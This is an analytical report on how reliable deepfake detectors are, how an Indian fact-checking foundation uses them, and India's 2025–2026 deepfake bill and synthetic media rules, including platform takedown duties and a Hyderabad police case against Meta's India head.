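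People can misread a detector's results even when they know its error rates. In a hypothetical case, people submit 1,000 clips to a fact-checker, and 200 of them are fake. The detector flags 90% of the fakes (its sensitivity), or 180 clips, and wrongly flags 10% of the 800 authentic clips (its false positive rate), or 80 clips. Of the 260 flagged clips, 180 are fake, so a flagged clip is fake about 69% of the time, not 90%.

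The answer depends heavily on how many of the clips are fake. If only 50 of the 1,000 were fake, the same detector would flag 45 fakes and 95 authentic clips, so only about 32% of its flags would be correct. Flags are therefore more reliable for a fact-checker whose readers send in mostly suspicious material than for a platform that scans everything.

A second detector helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose another tool with the same error rates examines the 260 flagged clips. If its errors are independent of the first tool's, it will flag 162 of the 180 fakes and 8 of the 80 authentic clips, so about 95% of the clips that both tools flag will be fake. If it makes exactly the same errors, it will flag all 260 again, and the share that are fake will stay at 69%. Real pairs of detectors probably fall somewhere between, because their developers may have trained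 them on similar media, and heavy compression by WhatsApp or Instagram can obscure the evidence from both. Two high scores for the Rawalakot clip would therefore not be two independent pieces of evidence, and 63% is not a very high score.

Running many detectors and reporting only a positive result would be less reliable than running one. With ten independent modules, each with a 10% false positive rate, an authentic clip would have about a 65% chance of triggering at least one. This matters for the yogi video because the foundation names a single Deepfake-O-Meter module that flagged it and does not say whether it ran others. The Quint disclosed that only two modules flagged the Choudhary clip, which is more useful to readers.

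A detector can also correctly find that an image was edited with AI without showing whether the event in it happened. *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next* (Alimardani, Castellanos and Santos, 2026) describes an image of a protester facing security forces in Tehran. Someone had used AI to sharpen it, and the Iranian authorities cited the visible traces of AI to call it a fabrication. Independent fact-checkers had verified the scene, which other cameras had recorded from several angles.

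### How detectors perform outside the laboratory

Alimardani and colleagues work for WITNESS, a human rights organisation that also runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a group of forensic experts who examine suspicious media for journalists and fact-checkers. *TRIED*, a benchmark for detectors that anlen and Wojciak published in 2026, draws on the group's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and on interviews. It is a checklist rather than a ranking, and covers performance on real-world material, clear explanations, access, fairness, regular updates and use alongside other methods.

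The cases show how detectors fail. Journalists in Mexico ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors and got conflicting results, and one tool flagged the original as manipulated. In another test, a detector correctly identified an AI-generated image but labelled it authentic after someone cropped it or lowered its resolution. The experts' own software produced a false positive on a recording of Ghana's president, and human analysts caught the error. Background music, overlapping voices and languages missing from the training data also made detection harder. Overlapping voices, for example, hampered the analysis of a supposed phone call between an Indian politician and an influencer. Most of what the foundation checks has already passed through social media, so it resembles these cases more than the clean, high-resolution material on which detectors work best.

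TRIED gives no error rates for Hive, Sightengine or the foundation's other tools. WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation*, which criticises Indian rules that rely on platforms' detection tools, cites the benchmark as demonstrating "significant false-positive and false-negative rates". That claim goes further than the evidence in the TRIED paper, which describes individual failures but doesn't measure how often they happen. anlen and Wojciak cite Deepfake-Eval-2024, which measured detectors' performance on deepfakes that had actually circulated. Both commercial and open-source detectors did poorly. The open-source ones improved significantly after further training on similar material, so a detector's accuracy depends heavily on its age and training data.

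Rakesh Dubbudu, founder of the Hyderabad fact-checking organisation Factly, told Shaikh (2025), in *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes*, that existing detectors cannot conclusively prove that a clip of under ten seconds is synthetic, and that such clips were becoming more common. Factly had more success with a three-minute investment video of Shah Rukh Khan. Several tools helped to establish that the voices were fabricated, and a link in the video led to a cloned government website. The foundation's checks of the Israel-Iran and Rawalakot videos do not give the videos' lengths, which would help readers judge the scores.

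Detectors are still useful. Reverse image search cannot find the original of a fabricated phone call, and anlen and Wojciak accept that a detector's result may then be the main evidence available. The foundation could reasonably publish such a result as "probably AI-generated", but it usually goes further, calling the claim false and citing the scores as confirmation.

### Corrections, methods and accreditation

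Searches turned up no corrections policy, written methodology or error rates from the foundation. Other Indian fact-checkers publish such rules. Factly's *Fact-Check Methodology* explains how it selects claims, and NewsMeter's *Fact-Check Methodology* commits NewsMeter to reviewing new evidence after a credible correction request and clearly marking any correction in the article.

In its check of the Kohli lookalike, the foundation wrote that the cricketer Rinku Singh was to marry "today, November 4". The month is probably wrong, because the check is at the top of the page, above checks of posts from 30 November and 1 December. Without a corrections page, readers have no obvious way to learn whether the foundation has fixed this kind of error, or a more serious one, such as calling an authentic video AI-generated. Publishing an error rate would take more work. The researchers could run their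 detectors on clips whose origin they already know, including authentic ones that WhatsApp has compressed, and report how often the tools were wrong.

The main form of accreditation is verified signatory status under the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles, which Factly holds. The code requires signatories to disclose their methods, funding and corrections policies, according to IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). It also requires them to document each fact-check well enough for others to replicate it. The Choudhary check would meet the replication requirement, since it links to the original video. The Israel-Iran check would be harder to replicate. A reader could run the clip through Hive again, but an updated version might give a different score, and nobody can look for irregularities that the researchers did not name.

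The same searches found no sign that the foundation is a signatory, though readers can check the network's public list to confirm. The foundation currently publishes several fact-checks a week, enough to meet the IFCN's required average of at least one a week over six months, or over twelve months in countries that already have five or more signatories. But the rules also require applicants to exist solely for fact-checking. Because the foundation also runs training programmes and campaigns, it would have to apply through a separate unit that only does fact-checking.

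## Proposals on deepfake law, detection tools and platform duties, 2025 to 2026

On 12 December 2025 the foundation published *How Should Deepfakes Be Regulated in India?* (Kumar, 2025), a short article supporting a deepfake bill that had reached India's parliament a week earlier. Rahul Kumar, a policy and advocacy intern (not Vineet Kumar, the founder), wrote the article. He does not claim to speak for the foundation, so it is signed commentary and not an official position. The foundation may have argued for other things in submissions to government or in its founder's public remarks.

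### What the bill proposes

Kumar writes that the bill has five core proposals, but lists only four:

1. People must give written consent before anyone makes or shares a deepfake of their face, likeness or voice.
2. Malicious deepfakes, such as those meant to defame, defraud or interfere with an election, become a crime.
3. A task force studies the effects on security, elections and privacy, and works with universities and companies on detectors.
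4. A fund pays for detection tools, police training, awareness campaigns and research.

The missing fifth may be watermarking. According to Bar and Bench's *Private member Bill in Parliament proposes criminalisation of malicious deepfakes*, the bill would require digital watermarks to make AI-generated media traceable. The article also says the bill creates offences without setting any prison term or fine, which is hard to reconcile with Kumar's praise for "penalties that actually work".

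The consent rule would do little to stop scammers like those who faked Sachin Tendulkar in 2024, because they would not ask for written permission. It would mainly help victims after a fake appears, since they could object without having to show that it deceived anyone. But the rule is so broad that it could also cover satire, and few politicians would give written consent to a cartoonish video of themselves.

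Shrikant Shinde, a Shiv Sena member of the lower house, introduced the Regulation of Deepfake Bill on 5 December 2025 as a private member's bill, meaning one from a lawmaker who is not a minister. Digital Policy Alert's *India* entry lists it as Bill No. 193 of 2024. The official record, Parliament of India's *The Regulation of Deepfake Bill, 2024*, shows that Shinde asked for leave to introduce the bill, the house agreed, and he introduced it, all without debate. Kumar takes the introduction as a sign that Parliament recognises the problem, which reads too much into a formality. He also says that such bills rarely become law but argues that they can prompt the government to act. Searches found no later stage for the bill. Rajya Sabha (2025) records that Mausam Noor had already introduced a similar bill in the upper house in February 2025, to criminalise deepfakes made without consent or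 without a watermark.

### The rules on synthetic media

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had published draft rules on synthetic media in October 2025, before the article appeared, but Kumar does not mention them. The draft (MeitY, 2025) would require large platforms to check users' declarations by technical means and ensure that no synthetic media appears without a declaration or label.

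The ministry adopted the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. According to WITNESS, the ministry had by then dropped a requirement for a visible label covering 10% of the content, limited the rules to audio and visual material, and excluded routine edits such as colour correction.

The rules apply to "synthetically generated information". *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, on the government portal Vikaspedia, explains that this means audio or visual material created or altered by computer so that it appears real and is likely to pass for a genuine person or event. Deepfakes, voice clones and invented scenes fit. The definition does not mention AI, so a speech spliced by hand to reverse its meaning might fit too. An old video with a false caption would not fit, although old and unrelated footage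 was the largest group in BOOM's election count.

In Indian law, an intermediary is a service that carries other people's content. An intermediary whose tools can create synthetic media must label any that is permitted. SCC Online (2026) lists the requirements: a noticeable label on pictures and video, a spoken disclosure before audio, and permanent provenance data where technically feasible. The service must not let users remove any of these.

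A label is not enough for some material. The ministry's FAQ, reproduced in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, lists what these services must try to block altogether. The list includes child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, false documents, deceptive impersonation and fabricated recordings of events. (The FAQ warns that it is not a legal document.)

Large social media platforms have further duties before a post goes online. They must ask the uploader whether it is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the post if either step shows that it is. These duties apply to platforms with more than five million registered users, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

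Removal deadlines are also shorter. After a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official, a platform has three hours instead of 36. It has two hours instead of 24 for complaints about nudity, impersonation or morphed images, and 36 hours instead of 72 for most other removal complaints.

Platforms have a strong reason to comply because of safe harbour, their protection under Section 79 of the Information Technology Act from liability for what users post. A large platform fails in its duties, and can lose this protection, if it knowingly permits or promotes synthetic media that breaks the rules, or fails to act on it. Platforms do not risk losing safe harbour by removing material in line with the rules, even with an automated tool. A platform that is unsure about a video therefore has good reason to take it down.

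The ministry has since drafted changes that would require the label to stay visible throughout a video, not just in its opening seconds, ThePrint reported in April 2026. Searches found no final version.

### How the rules compare with the bill

The bill, as the foundation's article describes it, mainly covers people who make and share deepfakes, while the rules mainly cover the services that carry them. Digital Policy Alert notes that the bill also applies to intermediaries, an overlap the article omits.

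| Subject | The bill, as the article describes it | The rules in force since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Written consent before making or sharing | No general requirement; services must try to block intimate images shared without consent |
| Labels | None listed, though the bill requires watermarks | Visible or spoken label, plus provenance data |
| User declarations | None listed | Large platforms must ask before publication |
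| Detection | Task force and fund to develop tools | Large platforms must check declarations by technical means |
| Takedown | No deadline listed | Two, three or 36 hours in most cases |
| Platform liability | None listed for India | Possible loss of safe harbour |
| Makers of deepfakes | Criminal penalties | Removal and account suspension; other laws may apply |
| Public education | Fund for national campaigns | Notices to users at least every three months |

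Kumar mostly describes foreign laws when he discusses labelling and platform liability. He notes that the EU requires labels, China requires visible watermarks and Britain makes platforms responsible for harmful synthetic content, but he does not say which of these rules India should copy.

The most important difference between the bill and the rules is on detection. The bill would fund work to improve detectors, while the rules require platforms to check uploads with the tools they have now. The fund is the more cautious idea, because detectors have performed poorly outside the laboratory. It would also suit the foundation, which works on detection software and already runs awareness campaigns with funding from Google.

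### One altered video, from upload to removal

The Surinder Choudhary clip, with its false remarks about Modi, appeared on Instagram a month before the rules took effect. If someone posted it today, it would go through these steps:

1. **Declaration.** Instagram asks whether the video is AI-generated. The uploader wants people to believe it, so the answer is no.
2. **Technical check.** Instagram looks for provenance data and runs a detector. The pictures are genuine and only part of the soundtrack is false, so a tool that examines only the pictures would probably miss the fake.
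3. **Label or block.** If the check succeeds, a label will probably not be enough, because a politician saying something he never said looks like deceptive impersonation. If the check fails, the clip appears without a label, and some viewers may take that as a sign that it is real.
4. **Complaint.** Choudhary reports the clip as impersonation, which gives Instagram two hours to act.
5. **Official notice.** A court or an authorised official can also order removal. In the ministry's own example, a notice that arrives at 11 a.m. requires action by 2 p.m.
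6. **Action against the uploader.** Instagram may suspend the account, must preserve evidence for investigators, and may have to disclose the uploader's identity where the law requires it.

The best evidence against this clip was the original recording, but the foundation published its check three days after the post. A moderator who has two hours to decide may have to do so without that recording. People can also complain about genuine recordings, and a moderator who accepted Ajit Doval's claim about his 2014 lecture would have removed authentic footage.

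### WITNESS's objections and the case for platform duties

In its submission on the draft rules, WITNESS (2025), the human rights organisation behind the TRIED benchmark, asked the ministry to withdraw the verification requirement because "AI detection is not an exact science". It is concerned that platforms will flag authentic footage of abuses and miss sophisticated fakes. False positives would be common because most uploads that platforms scan are genuine.

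WITNESS would rely more on provenance data and recommends open standards such as C2PA's Content Credentials. An editing tool that supports the standard adds a record of each change to the file and signs it cryptographically, so that another service can read the history and detect tampering. The Indian rules require neither a common standard nor a signature. Their identifier points to the service that handled the file but does not have to show what AI did to it, so a video with AI-generated subtitles could carry much the same information as one with an invented speech.

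People can forge provenance data or strip it out, as Alimardani and colleagues acknowledge. A missing record therefore does not show that a video is fake. Scammers can also use tools that never add the data. Provenance data is most useful to someone who wants to prove that a recording is genuine, such as a journalist or a witness to police violence.

WITNESS also wants AI developers to share responsibility by adding provenance data when their systems generate content. It argues that the rules in practice leave this work to platforms. That may be too pessimistic, because an image generator that counts as an intermediary would have to label its output. But the government has not settled which generators count as intermediaries. In July 2026 it told Parliament that this depends on what each service does, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

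Supporters of platform duties argue that they are urgent. Maheshwari (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, welcomed the draft as a way to hold creators and platforms accountable when deepfakes had already spread through politics and entertainment. This explains why platforms should act, but not how they should do so with unreliable tools. The ministry partly answers that question in its FAQ, which says that the measures need only be reasonable and appropriate and that platforms can use metadata as well as detectors. Platforms are also much easier to find than anonymous scammers, and they can remove an advertisement while police are still looking for whoever made it. WITNESS itself accepts very short deadlines for child abuse material and intimate images, where every view adds to the harm.

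Its objection is much stronger for political speech, where a wrongful removal during a protest or election may be impossible to put right later. The rules set no procedure for telling users about a detector's mistake or letting them appeal, according to WITNESS. The ministry has since issued an advisory calling on platforms to share government takedown notices, including the alleged violation, with the users affected, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advisory does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A, a separate power, and notifying users does not give them a way to appeal. It also may not be binding. In August an official said the ministry might adopt a rule obliging platforms to follow its advisories, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

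Officials can send takedown notices through Sahyog, a central government portal open to many agencies and to state governments. Human Rights Watch (2026) criticises it for having little transparency and few safeguards.

### The Hyderabad case against Meta's India head

In July 2026 police in Hyderabad opened a criminal case naming Arun Srinivas, the head of Meta in India, over altered videos of Modi on Facebook and Instagram. The videos circulated during large youth protests over leaked exam papers. According to The Week (2026), two local figures in Modi's party, the BJP, complained on 29 July, and police registered two cases the next day against Meta India, Srinivas and several account holders. Singh (2026), in *Meta India head named in FIR over posts targeting PM*, dates the cases to 29 July and lists alleged offences including identity theft, publishing obscene material and public mischief.

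Police are examining whether Meta failed to act after being notified of the content, but news reports disagree on whether it had been notified. According to Singh, one complainant said that notices had already gone to Meta, but The Star's *Hostile Modi clips trigger probe* (2026) quotes a senior police officer as saying that police were still preparing one. The three-hour deadline runs from a court order or an official notice, so it had not yet begun if the officer was right and no other authority had sent one. All the reported links were inactive by the evening of 30 July, but it is unclear whether Meta or the users took them down.

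The synthetic media rules also may not cover every video. One complainant described AI-generated clips of Modi with Donald Trump and a former minister as obscene and misleading. A clip that was obviously a joke may not meet the definition, which requires the material to appear real. Police could still pursue it under other laws.

The politics of the case make it a poor guide to how courts will treat platforms. Hyderabad is in Telangana, where the rival Congress party governs. On 31 July the state government relieved the cybercrime officer, V. Aravind Babu, of his duties. It did not officially link his removal to the case, but The Week cites sources who said the registrations had annoyed the chief minister. A police case is also only the start of an investigation, so this one does not establish that Meta has lost safe harbour or that Srinivas is personally liable.

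Even so, the threat of prosecution can affect what a platform leaves online. In December 2025, Delhi Police warned of legal action against Meta's local employees if the company did not remove an AI-generated video of Modi that Congress had posted. Meta restricted two such videos in India, Ziyauddin (2025) reported in *Congress' Controversial AI Video On PM Modi Gets Restricted By Meta*.
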